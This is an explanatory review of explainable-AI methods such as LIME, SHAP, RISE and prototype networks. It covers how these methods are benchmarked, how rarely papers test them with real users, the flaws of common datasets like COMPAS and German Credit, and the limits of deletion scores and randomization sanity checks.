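# Explanation methods for high-stakes AI and the benchmarks used to validate them

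## What explanation methods are and how they are tested

An explanation method is a procedure for explaining why an AI model gave a particular output, or how the model works inside. The field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Most modern AI models are neural networks, which learn millions or billions of numerical settings from examples, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off those numbers. This matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, as in a hospital, a courtroom, a bank or a self-driving car, and researchers often cite such cases as their reason for working on explanations. But they often test the explanations on convenience datasets, which are public datasets chosen because they are available and familiar, whether or not they represent the intended use.

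One example is the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, introduced in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). It classifies a photograph by comparing patches of it with typical patches from its training images, which the paper likens to the way radiologists compare a suspected tumor with prototypical tumor images. In tests on photographs of 200 bird species and on photographs of cars, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Several of the same researchers later applied the design to mammograms. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network reached high accuracy on its validation images while basing its predictions on regions with no medical relevance. The bird tests could not have revealed this problem. To fix it, a radiologist marked the relevant tissue on 30 images, and the team penalized the network in training for finding matches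 elsewhere.

The pattern continues in *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025), which opens with medicine and autonomous driving but evaluates its image classifier on birds and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. Familiar datasets are useful because they let researchers compare a new method with older ones on equal terms, and because readers can quickly see whether an explanation of a handwritten digit makes sense. *Learn-Explain-Reinforce* (2021), a paper on diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, gives roughly that reason for including digits as a toy example alongside its medical experiments. Using these datasets becomes a problem when they provide the only evidence for a method.

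### The main families of method

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the model's output. For a loan model, the features might be income and past defaults. For an image model, they are usually pixels, and the result is a heatmap (also called a saliency map) of colored regions laid over the picture.

LIME and SHAP are the two best-known attribution methods. LIME works on any model. It generates many random variations of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs. The weights in the formula are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, includes a photograph of an acoustic guitar that a network misclassified as electric, and LIME traced the mistake to the fretboard. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a payout among players who earned it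 together. The features are the players, and each gets credit for its average effect on the output across all possible orders of adding the features. The exact calculation usually takes too long, so SHAP estimates it by sampling.

Heatmap methods often use the same trick of disturbing the input and watching the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed one of them in *RISE*, citing medical diagnosis, autonomous driving and criminal justice. RISE covers an image I with random masks M₁ to M_N, each hiding different parts, and records the model's probability f for the class in question each time. The importance of a pixel λ is then

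S(λ) ≈ (1 / pN) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ),

where ⊙ means multiplying image and mask pixel by pixel, and p is the chance that a mask leaves a pixel visible. A pixel scores highly if the model tends to be confident whenever that pixel is showing. On a photograph of sheep, RISE indicated that the network recognized the white ones and took the black one for a cow. All three test datasets were everyday photographs. Pathologists have since taken an interest: *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes RISE as an option for tissue slides, and adds that the versions for newer transformer networks still need systematic validation.

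Counterfactual explanations describe how the input would have to differ for a model's output to change, for example "with $4,000 more income, the model would have approved this loan". One such method, CERTIFAI, searches for these changes with a genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the best ones over many rounds. *The Role of Explainable AI in Revolutionizing Human Health Monitoring* (2024) reports that CERTIFAI has been applied to a public diabetes dataset. The review also says counterfactuals provide causal inferences, but this is true only of the model. A lower glucose reading may change the prediction from diabetic to healthy even though the patient's disease has not changed.

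Concept-based explanations use ideas people have names for, such as wing color or the margin of a tumor. A concept bottleneck model predicts the concepts first and derives its answer from them, so a user who spots a wrong concept can correct it, as *Birds look like cars* (2025) notes. Other methods search for concepts inside an already trained network.

For text, the usual explanation is a rationale, which is the set of words or passages that a person or a model marks as the reason for a decision. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) trained one network to pick the few words that carry the most information about another network's output. Researchers also treat a language model's written reasoning as an explanation, although it need not match the computation behind the model's answer.

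Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of internal components that carry out a task together, or use tools such as sparse autoencoders to split the network's activity into features that a person can inspect. Some of this work aims only at scientific understanding, so it would be unfair to fault it for not helping a doctor or a judge.

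### Explaining a black box, or building a model people can read

Many of these methods are post-hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained. The alternative is a model designed to be readable, such as a short list of rules or a formula with few terms. ProtoPNet and concept bottleneck models are attempts to bring some of that readability to image models.

In *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018; revised journal version 2019) argued for using readable models instead. She reasoned that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the black box everywhere, because one that did would be a readable model that could replace it. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and the user does not know which. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge or doctor gets a wrong account one time in ten.

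Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate, at least for tables of data whose columns mean something. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from being able to interpret the results, which exposed problems in the data that they could then correct. Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, and for anyone with more than three priors. A readable model also lets judges see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS does not consider how serious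 the current crime is, so judges have to take the seriousness into account themselves, and they may not know this if they cannot see how the score is calculated.

COMPAS is a weaker example than it appears, however. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation suggests that people could read it if it were not a trade secret. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against neural networks. The case for readable models is less settled for images. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that people often cannot predict which patches a prototype network will treat as similar, so "this looks like that" may be less readable than it sounds. Nobody yet knows how to build a readable equivalent of a large language model, and post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues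 (2026), including Rudin, concede this in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of the field, but still prefer readable models wherever they are feasible.

In the mammogram study, the network relied on irrelevant tissue despite its readable design, but that design let the researchers see the problem and correct it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and utility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what people expect or believe. Utility is how much an explanation improves performance on a stated task, such as a diagnosis or an audit.

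Petsiuk and colleagues illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with an example. Suppose a network labels a photograph "car" partly because the picture contains a road. A heatmap that highlights the road is faithful, but it looks wrong to a person and would score poorly on a test that rewards heatmaps for falling inside a box drawn around the car. A heatmap confined to the car would look better but hide the model's use of the road. In medicine, hiding such evidence is the more dangerous error because it conceals a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to it, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

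An explanation can match a model's outputs without being faithful to how the model produces them. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Rudin points out that because both factors correlate with race in the data, an explanation could reproduce the predictions fairly well with the rule that the model predicts an arrest because the person is black. This rule would misdescribe how a model that does not use race reached its predictions.

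Some explanations do not even match the model's output. *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) describes a film review that a model rated positive. The explanation method from *Learning to Explain* selected the words "is was a vacant effort". When the model received only those words, it rated the review negative.

Faithfulness is hard to check because there is usually no known correct explanation to compare against. If we already knew what influenced the model's output, we would not need to estimate it, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) observe in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When a heatmap looks odd, either the model or the heatmap may be wrong, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) identifies as a central difficulty in testing attributions.

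An explanation can be faithful and plausible but still have no utility. Barnett and colleagues imagine a classifier for antique vases. A heatmap over the vase explains why the model detects a vase in the picture, but doesn't help an expert understand why it classifies the pattern as Roman rather than Asian. A similar problem arises in their own field, where doctors recommend a biopsy for any breast lesion with more than a 2% chance of malignancy. A label of "benign" or "malignant" alone therefore gives a radiologist little to act on, and a heatmap that only marks the lesion's location adds little. Tests of utility should measure the explanation's incremental value, which is the gain from showing it over showing the model's output alone.

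### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of tests. The classification's three levels differ in who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts do the real task, or a shortened version of it, with the help of an explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher measures whether the explanation helps them find more errors or make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These tests are rare in language research because they are slow and expensive, according to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

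Human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and simplified tasks. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the input and the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. The last two tasks test whether people have understood something about the model. Choosing between explanations mostly tests whether they like an explanation, so it is close to a measure of plausibility.

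Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes a proxy metric, a score that stands in for an unmeasured outcome. Examples include the number of terms in a formula and the deletion score that accompanies RISE, which measures how fast the model's confidence falls as the highlighted pixels are removed. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once studies with people have supported the type of model or the property that the score rewards. For example, if experiments have shown that people can use short decision trees, a researcher may reasonably report a more accurate short tree without another experiment. They also allow computed scores when a method is immature or a human experiment would be unethical. Their general principle is that "the claim of the research should match the type of the evaluation".

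Petsiuk and colleagues argue for leaving people out of the evaluation because people favor explanations that agree with their own judgment. They are right about faithfulness. Radiologists cannot tell by inspection which pixels a network used, so their approval would be evidence of plausibility. But the argument does not apply to utility, which depends on what people do with the explanation. Much of the confusion in this area comes from later authors using "functionally grounded" for tests of faithfulness, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim meant proxies for how well people would understand a model. A good deletion score may be evidence of faithfulness, but it does not meet their condition for a proxy until someone has shown that heatmaps with better scores help people more. Such studies are uncommon. Only 11% of the recent explainability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analyzed included any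 user study.

### From a benchmark score to a safer decision

A paper that opens with cancer and closes with a table of scores on bird photographs leaves the reader to fill in a chain of claims:

1. The method scores well on a convenience dataset.
2. Its explanations are therefore faithful on data from the domain.
3. They are therefore useful to a professional, over and above the model's output.
4. Outcomes are therefore safer for patients, defendants, customers or road users.

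Each link needs its own evidence. The first needs a score that measures what its name suggests. The second needs tests on domain data, which differ from other data in important ways. Mammogram collections are small, the signs of disease are subtle, and a model can use the type of equipment to predict the answer, as happened in earlier imaging studies that Barnett and colleagues cite.

Testing the third link requires experiments with the people who would use the explanation, in their working conditions. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that someone deciding at a bedside has to take in an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days, and that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they already know. A faithful explanation can still be unhelpful to either user. Its mere presence can also do harm if it makes a wrong prediction look well founded and so encourages automation bias,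 which is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

The fourth link is the easiest to forget because a tool that professionals have adopted seems to have proved itself. Clinics widely adopted older software that flagged suspicious spots on mammograms, but an influential 2015 study cited by Barnett and colleagues found that it did not improve diagnoses in practice. That software offered detection rather than explanation, but heatmaps could also be widely adopted without improving diagnoses.

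Researchers can test a later link without settling the earlier ones. If clinicians make fewer mistakes with a heatmap than with the prediction alone, the heatmap method's score on bird photographs hardly matters for that task. But without evidence of faithfulness, nobody knows why the heatmap helped, or whether it would still help after the hospital changes its scanner or updates the model.

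## What papers claim, what they test on, and how often people are involved

Several research teams have measured the share of explainable AI papers that include a test with people. Their results range from 0.7% to 22%, mostly because the teams collected different papers and searched them in different ways. Tests with the professionals who would use the explanations at work are even rarer.

### Papers that introduce a method

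Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method. They searched for words such as "explainable" and "interpretation" in the titles of papers from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. This returned 606 papers, from which they removed tutorials, workshop papers, irrelevant papers and papers that only applied or compared existing methods.

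Of the 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few example explanations that look sensible. Because authors choose the examples, this evidence shows only that the method can sometimes produce a plausible explanation. Computed scores appeared in 58% of the papers and user studies in 22%. Domain experts took part in 23% of the user studies, so only about 16 of the 312 papers (5%) tested a new method with domain experts. The reviewers did not read appendices, where authors sometimes report a small study, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

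Of the roughly 180 papers with scores (the 58%), 73 measured only one property of the explanations, often "coherence", the team's term for plausibility. Papers commonly measure coherence by comparing the explanation with what domain knowledge would lead people to expect, which does not test faithfulness.

Over the period, the share of papers with computed scores rose slightly and the share relying on anecdotes fell, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Earlier reviews found less testing of any kind. Nauta and colleagues cite one in which only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

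The record for counterfactual explanations is similar, even though supporters often recommend them as suited to the way people think. By 2021 researchers had published at least 100 methods for generating them. Of the 117 papers on the subject, only 25 (21%) tested the proposed method on people, and seven compared it with a rival method in a user study. Without such tests, designers have to guess what people want. In experiments at the University of Ulm, people preferred explanations that changed two or three features to those that changed only one, although many designers assume that a good counterfactual changes as few features as possible.

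### Claims of practical impact

Moshkovitz and colleagues collected 617 more recent papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, and had a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% reported an experiment on faithfulness, and 11% reported a user study. Another 4% or so simulated users instead of recruiting them.

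Of the papers, 76% claimed to demonstrate that their explanations had a concrete downstream impact. Even if every paper with a user study was among these, 65% of all the papers claimed an impact but had no user study.

The question's examples of an impact were debugging a model, improving its performance and finding spurious correlations. A researcher can show all of these without recruiting anyone, for instance by fixing a fault that an explanation exposed and measuring the model again. So the 65% of papers did not necessarily make unsupported claims about doctors or judges, and the 76% is a poor guide to how many papers cite high-stakes uses as their motive. The 76% does show that most authors want readers to think of explanations as practical tools.

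The language model's answers are also somewhat uncertain. The authors checked 25 of them by hand, about one per question, and agreed with 22 (88%). The 12% error rate is as large as the share of papers with user studies (11%), but I still expect that share to be roughly right.

The share of papers reporting a user study was between 9% and 11% at all six conferences in the sample. User studies are easier to identify than "concrete" impact.

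The 22% and 11% figures come from different kinds of samples, so they don't show that user studies became half as common. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while Moshkovitz and colleagues also included theory and analysis. This difference explains at most part of the gap, because even if every user study in the newer sample was in a paper that introduced a method, the share among those papers would be only 14%. The choice of conferences probably matters more. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same questions to papers from two conferences in the older sample, CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), 19% to 20% had user studies, close to the older figure. Mechanistic interpretability also makes up 19% of the newer sample, and some of that work aims at scientific understanding and isn't intended for users. Neither sample included conferences on human-computer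 interaction, where user studies are more common.

### Why one count is only 0.7%

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest figure. With a librarian's help, the team searched Scopus, a large database of published papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts containing "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers.

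A narrower search kept only papers whose title or abstract also had a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of the 253 papers that remained. They found a human evaluation in 128 and none in 109, and judged the other 16 off topic. The 128 papers are 0.7% of the 18,254.

The team counted the other 18,001 papers as having no human evaluation without reading them, so it could have missed some evaluations. The search terms do not include the word "study", so an abstract that reported "a user study with 40 nurses" or said "radiologists rated the heatmaps" would match only if it also contained one of the listed phrases. The search also could not find experiments described only in the main text. The 18,254 papers include any that only apply an existing method, such as a crop forecast with a SHAP chart, whereas Nauta's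 team counted only papers with a new method to test.

Nora Smith, a co-author, said in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that whether a paper uses human evaluators should be an easy question, but "it gets messy real fast". Researchers can normally keep adjusting a search until they find what they need, but a search that others can reproduce has to work as a single query. According to the paper, the share would rise only to 7% even if the search had missed nine out of ten human evaluations.

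Other reviews suggest that Suh's team missed many papers with human evaluations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) had already identified 97 from just five years. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found 82 that met strict criteria in healthcare alone. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. Even 607 would be only 3% of 18,254, although the two collections do not cover the same literature. The 0.7% figure is best read as a minimum for a very broad pool of papers.

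| Count | Papers examined | How the team found user studies | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, from twelve conferences, 2014 to 2020 | Reviewers read the main text | 22%, or about 5% with domain experts |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from recent machine learning conferences | A language model answered a question about each paper | 11% |
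| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers and preprints in Scopus | Keyword search of titles and abstracts, then reading of 253 papers | 0.7% |

Suh and colleagues' finding about the papers they did read is more reliable. Of the 237 on-topic papers whose titles or abstracts had words suggesting human evaluation, 46% contained no such evaluation. Some researchers argued that their model was explainable by design and needed no test. Others had trained the model on data from people, or had compared its explanations with human annotations, and treated that as enough. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a well-known 2017 article that criticized the field for neglecting such tests. Six of the eleven included a human evaluation, about the same rate as among the rest.

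### What the user studies test

A paper can count as having a user study even if it only asked a few students whether they liked an explanation. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 studies they examined recruited college students, even when the intended users were doctors, pilots or cybersecurity experts. Some relied on only two or three domain experts, and 13 did not report how many people took part. Many asked participants whether something was explainable, or had them choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors. Both approaches come closer to measuring plausibility than utility.

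Pičulin and colleagues reached a similar verdict in a much larger review of 607 papers. Most of the papers had studies that bore little resemblance to real users and conditions of use. They also found widespread problems with reproducibility, discussion of limitations, and comparison with a baseline or with placebo explanations. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but carries no useful information about the decision. If people do equally well with a placebo, the content of the real explanation did not help them, and any improvement came from having an explanation at all. Researchers also need a baseline without explanations to measure how much explanations add.

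The healthcare review kept few of the papers it found, even though its conditions were modest. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 and found 8,226 records after removing duplicates. They excluded 6,880 based on titles and abstracts. Of the remaining 1,346 papers, they excluded 967 that were not about healthcare and another 105 that were perspectives, the wrong type of publication or unavailable. They kept 82 of the 274 healthcare papers that were left.

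The reasons for rejecting the other 192 are informative:

- 84 had no user study, although the title and abstract had suggested that they might.
- 39 did not evaluate the explanation.
- 19 left out details of the study that the review needed.
- 19 used a simulated AI system, with a person playing the part of the model.
- 18 recruited people without relevant knowledge, such as participants with no medical background for a task on breast cancer.
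- 12 had no AI component, and one was not peer-reviewed.

Dividing 82 by 8,226 (1%) does not give the share of medical explanation papers that involve users, because the 8,226 records came from every field and the search had already favored papers that mentioned users or evaluation. The exclusion of simulated systems is debatable. A simulation lets researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong, which helps them study how people respond to errors. But it cannot show that a particular explanation method works, because participants never see the method's own mistakes.

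According to the review, most user evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance, so not all of the 82 studies measure medical benefit. Performance is the closest of the three to utility. Higher trust is an ambiguous result because it can mean more automation bias.

### How practitioners choose and check methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. The sample is small and mostly academic (24 respondents worked at universities and six in industry), so the survey provides little evidence about hospitals or banks, but it provides some about why people choose particular methods.

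Eighteen of the 34 gave ease of use and good documentation as a reason for their choice, and 16 gave popularity. Only ten said they chose a method because rigorous research supported it. Feature attribution was the most common type, but its 24 users named 16 different methods. Familiarity seems to influence the choice of method much as it influences the choice of dataset.

Half of the respondents intended their explanations for domain experts outside machine learning, but only four of all respondents ran a user study. When asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 13 had run sanity checks and 12 had used a clear numerical measure. The most common check tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. Eight respondents had not checked at all, and five of those assumed the explanations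 were right because they matched expectations.

Most respondents were still satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly and 11 said it had helped moderately, even though 15 reported not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. These answers are weak evidence that the explanations worked. People who found the methods useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and the paper cites earlier research in which data scientists were enthusiastic about explanation tools they misunderstood. However, many respondents wanted help with debugging or finding patterns in data. People doing that work can investigate a suspicious explanation and find out whether it was right, which a doctor with a patient waiting usually cannot do.

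Only three of the 34 gave compliance with regulations as a goal.

### High-stakes topics in AI safety research

The shortage of work on high-stakes settings may extend beyond explanation research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers had authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. The team used keywords and then an OpenAI language model to identify 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The model sorted these into eight categories, one of them for interpretability and transparency.

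The team reports that only 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic papers dealt with high-stakes areas. These are shares of all the generative AI papers (67 of 1,527 for the companies and 217 of 3,578 for the universities), not of the 1,178 safety papers. The totals are smaller than 9,439 because the team divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

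The high-stakes figures come from a separate keyword search of titles and abstracts, which defined some areas narrowly and others broadly. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, health insurance or clinicians, but the words "radiologists" and "patients" would not have qualified it. Any paper with the word "financial" counted as finance. By these rules, the companies had nine papers on medicine and nine on finance, while the universities had 53 and 36. The other areas were misinformation, accuracy, persuasion and similar behavior, commercial uses, disclosure, and copyright. There was no category for courts or self-driving cars.

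These figures count topics, so they don't measure how often researchers test explanations. A paper on chatbots that invent facts would count even if it had nothing to do with explaining a model, and a paper that tested an explanation with 50 doctors would count no more than one that mentioned clinicians once. The figures do suggest that these institutions publish little about generative AI in medicine or finance, though better search terms would probably find more.

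Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and poor access to data, since outsiders rarely see companies' records of how people use their systems. Explanation researchers also rarely have access to a bank's loan files or a court's records, so they use public datasets about similar subjects.

### The datasets behind the claims

The public image datasets are often photographs of birds or everyday objects. For tables of data about people, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit are common choices. These three are the most used datasets in research on algorithmic fairness, which is a rough guide to explanation research because both fields need public data about people and decisions. OpenXAI, a benchmark released in 2022 for comparing explanation methods, includes all three and presents its data as coming from high-stakes domains. The datasets do concern high-stakes subjects, but they are poor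 stand-ins for the decisions that lenders and courts make today.

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. No lender or employer faces that exact decision. The threshold also distorts comparisons between groups. In 1994 $50,000 was a high income, worth over $100,000 today, and only about a quarter of the people in the data earned more, including about one in nine of the women. A model that predicts a low income for every woman will be right about most of them. A different threshold could change both how a model appears to treat women and how that treatment is explained.

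The COMPAS dataset covers about 7,000 people whom the COMPAS tool scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Journalists at ProPublica assembled it for a 2016 investigation into racial bias. It has three problems for explanation research:

- The outcome is a new arrest, which depends on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
- ProPublica's processing kept some people who were rearrested but had less than two years of follow-up, while dropping comparable people who were not. This raised the apparent two-year rearrest rate from about 36% to 45%.
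- The data include COMPAS scores but not most of the answers that went into them. Researchers usually train their own model on a few columns such as age and prior offenses, so their explanations describe that model and not the one that courts use.

German Credit is the smallest of the three, with 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made in the 1970s. Bad loans are deliberately overrepresented. The widely used version has serious coding errors. Its foreign-worker labels are reversed, so 963 borrowers are listed as foreign workers when only 37 were. The column for sex is unreliable because one code covers both single men and women who were not single. A corrected version has been available since 2019.

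A faithfulness score cannot detect how errors like these affect explanations. Suppose a model trained on the faulty version rejects an applicant, and a feature attribution correctly reports that the foreign-worker column counted against her. The explanation is faithful to the model's arithmetic, but the sentence a loan officer would read, "being a foreign worker lowered your score", is false. Researchers can ignore this if they only want to know whether the attribution matches the model, but not if they claim that the explanation would help a borrower or a loan officer.

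### Counting motives and datasets together

The counts above do not show how often papers cite a high-stakes use but test only on convenience datasets. Measuring that would require recording both the stated motive and the dataset for each paper. Nauta and colleagues recorded the type of data, such as images or text, but not the stated motive or whether the data came from the intended setting. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 20 questions cover downstream impact and broad fields such as computer vision, but not individual datasets. Suh and colleagues recorded only whether a paper included a human evaluation. Some papers, such as those that introduced RISE and CHiQPM, do fit the pattern, but a few examples cannot show how common it is.

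A useful count would record at least the following for each paper:

1. The high-stakes setting it mentions, and whether the authors offer it as background or claim that their method is suitable for it.
2. The name, version and origin of every test dataset.
3. Whether the people, period and outcome in the data resemble those in the intended setting.
4. Who took part in any user study, what task they did, and whether the researchers compared the explanation with the model's output alone.
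5. Whether the authors limit their conclusions to what they tested.

The second and third items have to be separate because a dataset can come from the right domain and still be a poor test. A lending paper that uses German Credit would pass if the reviewer asked only whether the data concerned loans. The first item matters for fairness to authors, because a claim in the abstract that a method is ready for clinical use deserves a much stricter test than a sentence about hospitals in the introduction, which may just be a conventional opening.

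Some papers would be hard to classify. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that many studies did not adequately describe the contents of their datasets, which made their results difficult to compare. Reviewers should record missing information as a result, since it also keeps readers from judging whether the test was relevant.

The work would be manageable, because a random sample of 300 papers gives a margin of error of about six percentage points on a share near 50%. Nauta's team has put its list of 312 papers online, so another team could add the missing information to that list, but would need newer papers to cover anything after 2020.

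## What a benchmark score can and cannot show: theory and controlled tests

More than half of the method papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed reported a computed score. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use such scores, and sorted the scores into 41 types. The deletion and insertion scores are among the best known, and are simple enough to calculate by hand.

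### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed both scores alongside RISE. To calculate the deletion score of a heatmap, a researcher follows four steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Replace the most important pixels with a constant gray and record the model's new probability for the class.
3. Repeat with the next most important pixels until none are left.
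4. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the model's confidence fell quickly once the highlighted pixels were gone. For the insertion score, the researcher starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in order of importance, so a large area is good.

The same procedure works for a model with a few numerical inputs, a case that *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) studies in detail. One example is the model f = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c, where all three inputs equal 1 and deleting an input means setting it to 0.

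| | Delete a, then b, then c | Delete c, then b, then a |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After one deletion | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| After two deletions | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After three deletions | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Each deletion covers a third of the horizontal axis, and the average height over that third is the average of the outputs before and after the deletion. The first order gives (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.33, and the reverse order gives (0.95 + 0.75 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.67. An explanation gets the best possible score if it ranks the inputs correctly and the worst if it ranks them backward.

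Now suppose that f estimates the risk of pneumonia from a chest X-ray and that a is a cloudy patch in the lung. An explanation that ranks a first scores 0.33. If a is instead the mark of a hospital that treats many pneumonia patients, the weights and outputs are the same, so the explanation still scores 0.33. A measure of faithfulness should behave this way, because the model does rely on the mark, and an explanation that ranks it first could alert a radiologist. But it would be a serious mistake to take the good score as a sign that the model is safe, because the calculation doesn't include whether a has anything to do with disease.

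The score also depends only on how an explanation ranks the inputs, not on how much credit it gives each one. An explanation that credits a, b and c with 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 ranks them correctly, so it scores as well as one with the exact weights. The best possible score depends on the model. If the output is the larger of two inputs and both are 1, deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so every explanation scores 0.75, including a perfect one.

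Scores are hard to compare across models and datasets. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had an average insertion score (higher is better) of 0.98 on handwritten digits and 0.50 on ImageNet. The survey attributes the lower insertion scores to the larger images, not to worse explanations. LIME's deletion score (lower is better) appeared to improve greatly, from 0.39 on digits to 0.05 on ImageNet.

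Researchers also have to decide what to replace a removed pixel with. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the replacement can create false evidence. For example, pixels restored to a plain background may form an oval that the classifier labels a balloon. To reduce this problem, they start the insertion test from a blurred image. They don't use blur for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer a small blurred area from its surroundings. Hooker and colleagues' benchmark retrains the network on images with the pixels removed, so that the test images resemble its training data, but the test then partly measures the new network instead of the original.

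According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion rewards sharp heatmaps and insertion rewards spread-out ones, which helps explain why RISE does well on insertion while the paper's own method leads on deletion. The 2021 survey shows a similar split on ImageNet, where ε-LRP, which passes credit backward through the network layer by layer, had the best deletion score (0.014) but an insertion score of only 0.28, far behind RISE. When a paper reports only one of the two scores, the researchers may have chosen the one that makes their method look better.

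### Randomizing the model

A more basic test is whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. A fully randomized network has learned nothing, so a heatmap that explains what the original network learned ought to change. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network to memorize the shuffled labels. It matched those labels on over 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a heatmap for CT scans looked the same after the network was retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not have been explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

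Two methods passed, the plain gradient and GradCAM. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, and GradCAM uses gradients in a late layer of the network to make a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed however much of the network the team randomized. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

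Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, had a mixed result. Randomizing the top layers was enough to scramble which pixels counted for and against the class, but the outline of the bird in the test photograph remained visible. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken the randomized network's map for a sensible explanation.

Many researchers later used these tests to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They show that a map of random noise gets an excellent score, because any change in the map raises the score. They also argue that a faithful map should partly survive when only the upper layers are random. For example, if the lower layers do not respond to the flat surface of a lake, the upper layers cannot use it, whatever their weights. When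 the team hid parts of images and observed how the output changed, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it ranked below both under randomization.

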